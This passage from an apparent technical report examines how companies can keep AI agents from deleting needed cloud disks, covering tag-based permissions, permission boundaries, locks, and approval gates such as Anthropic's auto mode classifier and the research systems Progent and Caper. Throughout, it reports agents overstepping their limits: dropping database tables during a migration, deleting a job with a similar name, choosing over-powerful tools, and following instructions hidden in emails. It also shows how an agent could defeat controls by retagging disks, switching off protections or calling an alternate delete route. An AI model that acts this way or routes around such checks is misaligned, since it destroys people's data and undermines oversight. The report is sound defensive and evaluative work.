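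Their system failed more seriously when one event made many losses harder to recover. During the rush to buy, recovery fell from 75% to 25%, and in 59% of runs agents exceeded the limit while the system still recorded them as within it. The simulation used invented prices, so these percentages don't predict how often a real budget would fail. Snapshots could also fail together. If all 200 depend on one encryption key and someone has deleted it, each disk's chance of recovery falls from 90% to zero.

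The agent also shouldn't supply its own scores. In the same simulation, agents that falsely reported final payments as refundable exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the model proposes an action, and an ordinary program prices it and compares the price with the remaining reserve. The program's prices can still be wrong, but the agent can't lower them to get an action approved.

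Even a rough score can help by ranking the disks, without giving the exact risk of each one. Suppose a score based on age, size and last use puts 80% of the needed disks among the 20 that look riskiest. The company sets those 20 aside and deletes the other 180 after taking snapshots. At an average risk of 0.5%, the 200 disks include one needed disk on average, so the 180 include 0.2. Deleting the 180 saves $14,580 after the cost of snapshots, with an expected loss of $10,000. That leaves an expected net gain of $4,580, compared with an expected net loss of $33,800 from deleting all 200.

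A ranking can't show where to stop, though, because the order could be the same whether all 200 disks are safe to delete or half of them are needed. The company still has to check some of them to decide how far down the list it can go. A score of 0.4 also doesn't mean twice the harm of 0.2 unless someone has tied the scores to actual losses. Scores from different tools may not measure the same thing. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) uses "blast radius" for the distance between two actions in a company's structure, weighted by sensitivity. Under this definition, the distance between reading a disk and deleting it is zero, because both actions concern the same disk.

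Parisel recommends that the company record why it chose a threshold and which version of its resource list it used, and that it review the threshold when its systems or risk tolerance change. Individual scores go out of date faster, so the program should recalculate a disk's score immediately before deleting it.

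## Limiting access by resource

A company that has decided which of its 200 disks are safe to delete can enforce that decision with tags, because the provider's permission rules can check a disk's tags even though they can't estimate the loss from deleting it. Whoever reviews a disk and finds it useless tags it "cleanup: disposable", and the agent's credential lets the agent delete only disks with that tag.

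### A policy for disposable disks

On AWS, the rule could look like this, with a placeholder for the account number:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:DeleteVolume",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:111122223333:volume/*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceTag/cleanup": "disposable" }
    }
  }]
}
```

"Action" is the operation, and "Resource" covers every disk in the account, in every region. The condition narrows this to disks with the right tag. AWS's *How do I use IAM policy tags* contains a very similar policy, which lets someone detach or delete only disks whose Owner tag is "Mary".

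The asterisks are normal for this kind of rule. Tag-based policies put wildcards in the resource field and use conditions to limit access, according to NCC Group, a security consultancy. An engineer who removes the condition to get rid of an error message therefore gives the agent permission to delete every disk in the account.

The company could list the disks' identifiers under "Resource" instead. That works without tags, but somebody has to edit the policy for each new batch.

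### How AWS decides on one request

An agent might ask to delete an old test disk tagged "disposable" and then an untagged disk that holds the customer records. AWS (2025) describes the order in which its software checks the policies that apply. An "organisation" is a group of accounts that a company manages together.

| Step | What AWS checks | Disk tagged "disposable" | Disk with no tags |
|---|---|---|---|
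| 1 | Whether any policy explicitly denies the request | No denial | No denial |
| 2 | The organisation's limits on resources | Allowed | Allowed |
| 3 | The organisation's limits on principals | Allowed | Allowed |
| 4 | Policies attached to the resource itself | None | None |
| 5 | Policies attached to the agent's role | Allowed, because the tag matches | Refused, because nothing allows it |
| 6 | The role's permissions boundary | None set | Not reached |
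| 7 | The session policy | None set, so AWS allows the request | Not reached |

The agent can't delete the customer records because no rule allows it, which AWS calls an implicit denial. But a role has the combined permissions of all its policies, so if somebody adds a policy that allows every disk operation, the agent can delete the records even though the first policy hasn't changed.

A permissions boundary (step 6) prevents this. According to AWS, a role with a boundary has only the permissions that both the boundary and the role's own policies allow. If the boundary allows the agent to read everything and delete only disposable disks, a careless addition to the role's policies doesn't allow the agent to delete anything else.

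A session policy (step 7) can narrow access further for a single job. A program that requests temporary credentials for the agent can attach a policy naming the 20 disks in that day's batch, and the agent then can't delete any others, even disposable ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends the general approach of tying permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's lasting identity.

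Some resources, such as storage buckets, can have their own policies. If one of these grants permission directly to the agent's session, a request can succeed even if the boundary or session policy doesn't allow it, but an explicit denial in either still blocks it.

### Why "not production" includes untagged disks

A company that hasn't tagged any disks as disposable may be tempted to use the environment tags it already has. It would keep the policy above but replace the condition:

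```json
"StringNotEquals": { "aws:ResourceTag/environment": "production" }
```

A policy that allows an agent to delete any disk whose environment tag isn't "production" also allows it to delete a disk with no environment tag. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, a condition that requires a value to match is false when the tag is missing, but a condition that requires a value *not* to match is true. The comparison is also case-sensitive, so the policy doesn't protect a disk tagged "Production".

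In the earlier tagging example, the not-production policy lets the agent delete 162 of the 200 disks, including the nine with no tag and the three tagged "prod". The disposable-tag policy allows no deletions until someone tags a disk as disposable.

The word "not" can be correct in a rule that denies access, because its effect there is reversed. The table shows how each kind of rule treats a disk with no tags.

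| Rule | Effect on an untagged disk |
|---|---|
| Allow deletion if cleanup is "disposable" | Doesn't allow it |
| Allow deletion if cleanup is "disposable", with "IfExists" added | Allows it |
| Allow deletion if environment is not "production" | Allows it |
| Deny deletion if environment is "production" | Doesn't block it |
| Deny deletion if cleanup is not "disposable" | Blocks it |

The suffix "IfExists" makes a condition true when the value it checks is missing. In one of AWS's examples, a policy meant to let people start certain types of virtual machine stops them from starting any, because starting a machine also involves things like disk images, which don't have a machine type. Adding "IfExists" fixes that policy, but an engineer who applies the same fix to the disk-deletion policy makes every untagged disk deletable.

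A "Null" condition can require the environment tag to exist, which protects the nine disks without one but not the three tagged "prod".

A colleague might also start using a disk after someone has tagged it "disposable". AWS policies can include date conditions, so the company could make the permission expire after a few days and recheck the disks before renewing it. Shajari proposes a stricter control, a gate that rejects a queued action if the agent's authority has changed since the action was approved, but tested it only with simulated trading.

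### Who can change the tags

If the agent can edit tags, the disposable-tag policy barely limits it. It can tag the customer records "disposable" and then delete them, and AWS will allow both requests. Under the not-production policy, it only has to remove a tag. An agent can do this without bad intentions, because when a request is refused over a missing tag, it may well see the tag as the problem and add it. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after a temporary failure.

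An agent that creates disks needs to tag them. AWS's help page shows how to allow tagging only as part of creating a disk or machine, so the agent can tag its own new disk but can't change the tags on an existing one.

An agent that can edit a Terraform file that sets tags may also be able to change them without having any tagging permission itself. The operations a company needs to block can change too. By default, S3, AWS's file storage service, doesn't use the tags on its general purpose buckets to control access. According to AWS's *Enabling ABAC in general purpose buckets*, when a customer turns this feature on, the old operations for changing a bucket's tags stop working and two with different names replace them. A company that had blocked only the old operations would have to block the new ones too.

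The PutBucketAbac operation can also turn the feature off. With the feature off, a rule that denies deleting buckets tagged "production" presumably has no tag to match, so it blocks nothing. An agent with permission to use that operation could therefore remove the protection without changing any tags or policies.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) applies the same principle to a gate built for agents. It keeps the rules and keys on a separate machine from the agent, so an agent that an attacker has taken over can't rewrite its own rules. An AWS role likewise shouldn't be able to edit its own policies or switch to a more powerful role.

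### Operations that ignore the resource

Some operations can't be limited to individual resources. AWS describes the resource-level permissions of EC2, its service for virtual machines and their disks, as "partial". For example, according to an answer on AWS's community forum, tags can't limit the operation that lists virtual machines. An agent that needs the list gets the whole list, including production machines.

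Listing resources does no damage by itself, although it gives the agent identifiers to use elsewhere. Being unable to restrict an operation to particular resources matters more when the operation deletes or overwrites something. AWS publishes tables for each service showing which operations can be restricted to named resources and which conditions they support. If a destructive operation supports neither kind of restriction, the permission check can only allow or deny the operation as a whole. The company then has to withhold the operation, run the agent in an account that can't reach anything important, or check each request itself before passing it to AWS.

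### What each boundary leaves open

Besides limits based on tags and named resources, permission systems can set limits at the level of the account, the individual resource or the tool. Most of these work only if the agent lacks a particular permission.

| Boundary | What it stops | What it leaves open | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts for production and staging | A staging credential deleting production resources | Everything in the staging account | A production credential the agent can find, or a rule granting access across accounts |
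| Resource-level permissions | Deleting anything without the right name or tag | Resources with the wrong tag | Permission to change tags or policies |
| Organisation-wide denial | The listed deletions, by any role in the accounts it covers | Any operation its author left out | Permission to edit the organisation's policies |
| Deletion protection on an AWS database | Deleting the whole database through AWS | Deleting the tables inside it | Permission to change the setting |
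| Azure delete lock | Deleting the resource through Azure's management interface | Deleting the data inside it | Permission to remove locks |
| Terraform's prevent_destroy | Terraform plans that would destroy the resource | Deletion with any other tool | Permission to edit the Terraform files |

Separate accounts are the easiest limit to explain, because a staging credential has no permissions in the production account unless someone grants them. Tianzhou (2026), in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, goes through the Replit incident and lists six controls in the order in which they would have stopped it. Separating production comes first, and never giving the agent a production credential comes second. (Tianzhou's company, Bytebase, sells a product that controls access to databases, but neither of these steps requires it.)

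An account boundary doesn't restrict what an agent does inside the account. If someone copied the customer records to a staging disk to investigate a bug and then lost the original, the only remaining copy is in the account where the agent may delete freely. The boundary also can't prevent an agent from using a production credential that someone left in a file, like the over-broad token at PocketOS.

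An organisation-wide denial suits rules that should hold for every agent, including future ones. For example, a company could forbid every role in its production account, except one for administrators, to delete a disk that isn't tagged "disposable". An agent using a new credential with excessive permissions still couldn't delete an untagged disk that holds customer records. In AWS, one type of organisation policy limits the principals in an account, and another limits who can use the account's resources. A rule of the first type therefore doesn't stop somebody from outside the organisation who has access.

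Azure locks override users' permissions. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* describes a delete lock, which blocks deletion but allows changes, and a read-only lock, which blocks both. A lock on a group of resources covers everything in the group, including resources added later. If any resource in the group has a delete lock, an attempt to delete the whole group fails without deleting anything.

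But a lock applies only to requests that go through Azure's management interface. A lock on a database server prevents anyone from deleting the server, but anyone with access to the database can still delete the records in it. Similarly, Azure has two operations for deleting a shared folder in a storage account, one in the management interface and one in the storage service itself. A lock on the account blocks only the first. An agent that gets an error from the first and tries the second would delete the folder without removing the lock.

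Locks can also disrupt ordinary work. A read-only lock on a group prevents people from starting the virtual machines in it. A delete lock on the group that Azure's backup service creates causes backups to fail, because the service can't delete old restore points. On a group with machine-learning clusters, a delete lock prevents Azure from removing idle machines, so the company keeps paying for them. People who run into these problems are likely to remove the lock, which anyone with the Owner role can do.

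Deletion protection is a setting that makes AWS refuse to delete a database until someone turns the setting off, which takes one extra request. It's a good defence against a mistaken command, but an agent that can change the database's settings can turn the protection off and then delete the database.

The prevent_destroy setting in a Terraform file makes Terraform report an error instead of destroying a resource. At DataTalks.Club, it would probably have stopped "terraform destroy" if the files in use had included it for the database. But it wouldn't have affected the AWS commands the agent was using a few minutes earlier. Removing the resource's whole entry from the file also removes the setting, and Terraform then treats the resource as something to delete.

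Google Cloud has close equivalents to several of these. It separates systems into projects, its permission rules can depend on a resource's name or tags, and it has denial rules that override allowances. An administrator can also put a lien on a project, which prevents anyone from deleting the project until the lien is removed. The lien doesn't prevent an agent from deleting the project's disks one at a time.

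### Policy systems built for agents

The provider's rules apply to credentials, each of which an agent often uses for many different tasks. Several research systems instead write new rules for each task and check every tool call against them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more thoroughly tested of these systems.

A Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on the values that the agent passes to it. Progent checks denials before allowances, as AWS does, and blocks any call that no rule covers. If a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails and send them the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, the rules might allow reading the last 20 emails and sending a Slack message only to that user. If one of the emails contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent may try to follow them, but Progent blocks the call because no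 rule allows sending email.

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. Hidden text could influence these revisions too, so Progent compares the set of calls that the old policy P allows, A(P), with the set that the new policy P′ allows, A(P′). If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy permits nothing that the old one blocked, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. An ordinary logic program makes this comparison, so the language model can't override the result.

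For the storage job, cutting the list of deletable disks from 200 to 180 would go through automatically. But even a list of 20 would need approval if it included a disk that wasn't among the original 200.

The main test was AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material that the agent reads. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many of its real tasks as it did without a defence. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the rules. It's an old model, and newer ones resist these attacks better without help, but Progent still reduced the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

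In those tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. Only 6% of the revisions were expansions, so reviewing them wouldn't take much time.

Shi and colleagues also tested an older defence, an operation-only check in which a model chooses the tools needed for a task and removes the rest. It let more attacks through than Progent, and the agent finished fewer of its real tasks, because the check could only block or allow a whole tool. This is direct evidence that checking a call's details can improve safety and usefulness at the same time.

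None of this measures how well Progent would prevent a mistaken deletion. The attacks tried to get the agent to do something the user hadn't asked for, while the cleanup agent's job is to delete disks. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires. Progent's rules also use only the values in the call, and a delete request contains the disk's identifier but not its tags. If the disk with the customer records is on the approved list, Progent will allow its deletion.

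*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, that people make mistakes when writing them, and that hostile text could lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The approval step protects against hostile text only if someone reviews the expansions, and it doesn't correct a policy that was too broad from the start. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) similarly notes that in such systems generally, an estimate of what a task requires can be too narrow or too broad.

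*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for cloud administration with Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. A gateway sends the agent's identity, the user, the tool and its arguments to a separate program that applies the rules. The sample policy lets an agent read within its own area, requires a person's approval for disruptive actions in production, and always blocks requests to reduce a service to zero running copies.

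Few companies seem to have access controls this detailed. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), fine-grained permission control is still uncommon in agents, and IronClaw, one of the agents it examined, has just four permissions. The research systems are also hard to compare. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate them, and argues that tests should count false blocks, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

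### Whether detailed rules are worth the upkeep

Detailed policies, however, take a lot of work. Somebody has to write them, test them and fix them when they block a legitimate job. Companies that can't keep their tags consistent for billing are unlikely to do better when the tags control deletion. If people trust a badly maintained policy, it may even be worse than having no policy.

AWS claimed the opposite when it announced tag-based rules for S3, saying they reduce the need to update policies as people and resources come and go. That's true of the policy text, since the disposable-tag policy stays the same whether the company has 200 disks or 2,000. But much of the work moves to maintaining the tags, which AWS's claim doesn't cover.

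Separate accounts avoid most of this work. Nobody has to tag anything for AWS to refuse a staging credential in production, and a new production disk has this protection from the moment it exists. Moving an existing system into its own account can be a big job, but the company only has to do it once. A company with limited time should start there. (Measurements of what narrower permissions achieve in databases come later, with recovery.)

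But an account boundary isn't enough for an agent whose job is to clean up production, where 41 of the 200 disks in the tagging example appear to belong. That agent must be able to delete some production disks but not others, which requires a resource-aware rule. If the agent can read freely and has only one destructive operation, the company only has to maintain one condition and one tag.

The disposable-tag policy can also tolerate fairly sloppy tagging, because a missing tag wastes only a small amount of money. The agent leaves an unlabelled disk alone, which costs $8 a month, so keeping all 12 of the doubtful disks costs $1,152 a year. Under the not-production policy, the agent is allowed to delete those disks if nobody has labelled them, and one of them could hold data worth $500,000.

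### Auditing an existing credential

Most companies will start with an agent that already has a credential, and often nobody knows exactly what the agent can do with it. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a coding agent dropped a production table because reusable instructions it had loaded contained the command. Migdal works in the industry that sells protection against this, but he is right to ask whether a company knows which resources each of its agents can access. An administrator can find this out for an AWS credential in six steps.

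1. List every credential the agent can reach, including any in files it can read.
2. For each one, collect all the policies that apply, and look for wildcards that include deletion, such as permission for every disk operation.
3. Use AWS's tables to list the operations that delete or overwrite something. Include those that delete snapshots or shorten the time that backups last.
4. List the actual resources that each operation could affect today, including the untagged ones.
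5. Mark every resource that nobody could restore in time. A snapshot doesn't count if the same credential can delete it.
6. List the permissions that would remove a protection, such as changing tags, editing policies or turning off deletion protection.

The dry-run option described at the start of this report helps with the fourth step. An administrator can use the agent's credential to send a dry-run deletion for each of the 200 disks. This tests all the layers of policy together, which is more reliable than reading them. It doesn't show whether the agent could change a disk's tag and then delete the disk, so the sixth step is still necessary.

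The administrator should also consider what agents can do together. Parisel studies how permissions held by different agents can combine. For example, one agent might keep the inventory and edit tags, while another can delete disks tagged as disposable. Neither can delete the customer records alone, but if the first agent tags the records' disk as disposable by mistake, the second has permission to delete it.

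For the storage agent, the results might look like this.

| What the credential could delete | Could anyone restore it? | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| 150 disks that have snapshots | Only if the snapshots survive | Limit deletion to disks tagged "disposable" |
| 50 disks with no snapshots | No | Block deletion until each has a snapshot |
| All the company's snapshots | No | Remove the permission |

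Removing the agent's permission to delete snapshots should come first. This takes one edit and prevents the agent from destroying both a disk and its only copy. The agent doesn't need that permission to delete disks.

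## Reviewing each action before it takes effect

Even with a narrower credential, the agent can delete any disk tagged "disposable", including one that a colleague tagged by mistake. An approval gate can catch such mistakes by checking each deletion before it happens. The gate might be a person who clicks "approve", a language model that judges the request, or a program that first runs the command in an isolated copy and examines the result. How well each works depends largely on the information it gets about the disk.

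| Gate | What it works from | Can it tell a needed disk from a useless one? |
|---|---|---|
| A person shown the command | The operation and the disk's identifier | Only if the person looks the disk up |
| A language model used as a classifier | The user's messages and the agent's requests | Only if those identify the disk |
| A trial run | The changes the command made in an isolated copy | Only if the copy includes the disk |

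### What a 93% approval rate means

When Anthropic announced auto mode as an alternative to permission prompts in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code asked users by default before every file change and command. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The post warns of approval fatigue, in which people who get too many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the approval rate at 97%.

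An approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer was careless. If an agent proposes nothing harmful all week, the reviewer should approve everything. Suppose instead that three of every 100 prompts are for harmful actions. A perfect reviewer rejects those three and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects three prompts at random also approves 97%, but lets through nearly all the harmful actions. To tell the two reviewers apart, you would need to know which prompts each one rejected.

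Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That rate doesn't measure the same thing as the rate for prompts, since people may reject a plan because it's a poor way to do the job rather than because it's dangerous. But it suggests that users are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to read.

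Many users have also changed their settings to get fewer prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Better evidence on human reviewers comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. An unnamed research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

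Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode, which uses a classifier in place of the person, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone, and let through the other 110.

The testers also refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on. They refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

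The testers had less to lose than a developer working on a real system, so they may have been less careful. The study also measured only whether dangerous commands were blocked, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He would rather run agents without access to anything that could do serious harm.

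These results affect when an agent should ask for review. The earlier disk calculation assumed a reviewer who catches nine mistakes in ten. If the reviewer catches a share c of mistakes, the expected gain from asking about one disk is $61 − $50,000 × (1 − c) × p, where p is the chance that the company still needs the disk. With c at 13.6% and p at 0.5%, asking about all 200 disks loses an expected $31,000, only slightly less than the $33,800 lost by deleting them without asking. At that risk, asking would break even only if the reviewer caught about 76% of the mistakes.

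A person who sits down to review a list of disks would probably do better than a tester interrupted while coding. But the testers saw a clearly dangerous command, and even an alert reviewer has much less information when a request shows only a disk's identifier.

### What auto mode reads

Auto mode lets some routine actions, such as reading files, run without review. It sends most others, including shell commands and calls to outside services, to the classifier. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the exact commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return.

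Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It leaves out tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them, through a web page or a file. When the company tried including both, the classifier did worse on its test of actions that went too far.

The disadvantage is that the classifier can't tell how the agent chose a target. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete the disks nobody needs. The agent looks up a disk, finds the tag "production" and asks to delete it anyway. The classifier sees the user's request and the delete command with the disk's identifier, but it doesn't see the tag because that was in a tool result. Unless the user's message or an earlier command identifies the disk, the classifier has no reason to treat it differently from the other 199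 disks. A user could partly fix this by listing the approved identifiers in the original message.

The classifier is supposed to decide whether the user authorised the particular action, not just whether it would help with the task. In one example from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode's rules call for blocking the deletion, because the job might not be the one the user meant and might belong to somebody else.

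The classifier decides in up to two passes. The first is fast, outputs only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model runs a second pass in which it reasons before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user.

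Anthropic tested this two-pass review on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the excessive actions. Adding the second pass cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That is about nine misses in a sample of only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

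In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A classifier could easily make the same mistake with disks, because "clean up our storage" sounds like broad permission to delete data.

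### An independent test of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about deleting code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how clearly they state the task, how many things they might cover and whether the setting is low-risk or high-risk. A typical vague prompt is "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each prompt, a fixed rule based on ticket, owner and environment determines which targets the user has authorised.

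Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected a target outside the authorised set. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0%. Ji and colleagues say this rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

| | Anthropic's cases | AmPermBench, all actions | AmPermBench, only actions the classifier judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions allowed | 17% of 52 | 81.0% of 142 | 70.3% of 91 |
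| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 | 19.8% of 111 | 31.9% of 69 |

The main difference is that Anthropic collected excessive actions from ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately places authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, with similar names. Auto mode never sent 51 of the 115 missed actions to the classifier, because it treats actions of that kind as routine. The last column of the table excludes them. Even then, the classifier missed most of the harmful actions it judged, and it blocked nearly a third of the harmless ones.

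A language model, Claude Opus, also did most of the labelling by comparing each action with the list of authorised targets. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels changes the miss rate only to 79.6%. If the model made errors at the same rate on the rest, about 30 of the 253 labels would be wrong. Even if all 30 were harmless actions counted as misses, the miss rate would be about 76%, so labelling errors don't explain the result.

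Auto mode missed 94.4% of the unauthorised actions when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a broad group. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier is more likely to flag bulk commands than precise ones aimed at the wrong target. Part of the gap comes from the mix of tasks, and the pattern is weaker within each task. If their explanation is right, such a classifier might stop an agent from deleting 200 disks in one command but allow it to delete just the customer records.

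In the high-risk settings, misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Auto mode blocked more actions near production but was not much better at identifying which production targets the user meant. Across all tasks, the agent safely completed 32.8% with auto mode and 29.7% with no gate.

The ambiguity affects more than one product. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, tested several coding agents and models on harmless but underspecified instructions for running computer systems. The agents consistently acted on the wrong target or went beyond the user's intended scope.

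### Changes since the test

AmPermBench tested auto mode as it was in April 2026. Since then, Anthropic has given the classifier more information about what some commands would affect. It now receives the repository's status before a git command that could discard unsaved work, and information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't describe an equivalent for cloud disks. It has also added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve.

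Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

Anthropic also supports the change with data from real sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. However, a model graded the harm, and the people using the two modes may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, which would include deleting production disks.

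### Clearer rules for a classifier

A classifier can also do badly because its rules are vague. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models that answer fixed questions about a proposed action, such as whether it permanently deletes data, and give each answer as a probability. Ordinary software then uses the answers to allow the action, block it or ask the user. The test set contained 2,643 invented tool calls. Some of the harmless ones closely resembled harmful ones, for example a deletion command quoted inside a note.

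With one-sentence rules, the model Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of the hazards and interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions (30.6%). When each rule also had examples of what did and didn't count, it detected 98.2% and interrupted 12 (4.8%). Three strong models kept most of the improvement when the same boundaries between what did and didn't count were written as ordinary paragraphs, which suggests that stating the boundary matters more than the format.

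Models wrote and labelled all the cases, and Beno works for a company that sells this kind of gate. The scores also leave out the small share of cases that nobody could decide from the call alone. Deciding whether a disk is needed would often be such a case. A clearer rule could require the classifier to block the deletion of customer records, but the classifier would still need information about which disk holds them. To supply such information, Beno's design includes a second version of the test that adds trusted facts about the project.

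### Running the command before approving it

A permission system can check what a command does to local files by first running it on an isolated copy of them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that works this way. The paper gives the example of `make clean`, a command that programmers use to delete temporary files left over from building a program. What the command deletes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile, so a reviewer who reads only the command can't tell whether it will delete only the temporary files or the source code and the record of past changes.

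Caper saves a snapshot of the isolated environment where the agent is working, runs the agent's command there and holds back the output. It records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which network connections it tried to make. It sends a short report of these effects to a language model, along with the user's task, the earlier conversation and the command. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the output to the agent. If it doesn't, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. POLAR lists the steps that should reverse an action but doesn't carry them out.

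In one test, the user asked for a database migration, which updates the layout of a database's tables. The agent's command did that but also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on two benchmarks. One of them, SABER, contains 682 tasks in which an agent could do harm while carrying out a development request, for example by leaking a password or deleting data. With Caper, runs ended in harm on 6.7% of the tasks, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the other systems and 19.7% for the same agent with no gate. Caper achieved part of this reduction by stopping more often, and the agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4% without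 a gate.

The researchers built the other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, by extending the test projects from an existing system called YoloFS. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, a tool that the user asks the agent to run also deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper's runs ended in harm on 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for each of the six other systems. Caper blocked one of the 102 safe versions.

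The twins make it possible to see what the report of effects contributes. The table shows the same approving model with different information.

| Information given to the approving model | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Task, conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

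Predicting the effects of commands prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the model still blocked most of the harmless commands because it couldn't be sure they were safe. Observing the effects let it stop blocking the harmless counterparts of harmful commands.

The timing of the review also matters. YoloFS shows the agent what changed after each command and leaves it to undo any damage. A person reviews the accumulated changes later. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

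These comparisons call for some caution. Wu and colleagues measured auto mode's 14.8% on SABER with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result is evidence about the design but doesn't measure the product with Anthropic's own models. YoloFS-Ext hides every harm inside a tool, which is the situation Caper was built for. Each system attempted each task only once, and neither benchmark included an attacker who had adapted to Caper.

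Trial runs added only about half a second to each allowed command, and the total model cost was $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 for the same approver without the report.

### Why this doesn't work for a cloud disk

A request to delete an AWS disk takes effect on Amazon's computers, outside the isolated environment. If Caper allowed the request out during the trial, AWS would delete the disk before the model had made its decision. Restoring the snapshot would revert the agent's local files but would not bring back the disk.

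Caper avoids this by turning off outside network access during the trial. The delete request then fails, and the report shows an attempted connection to AWS, but not what the disk holds or whether it has a snapshot. Wu and colleagues suggest sending such requests to a program that records them and returns placeholder answers. The reviewer would then see the exact request, but the placeholder answers wouldn't show what the real deletion would destroy.

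A company could try the deletion in a test copy of its cloud account, but the result would depend on how closely the copy matched production. If nobody had copied the accountants' quarterly job, deleting the disk it uses would break nothing in the test. For most companies, asking the provider about the real disk without changing it is more practical.

### Plans and dry runs

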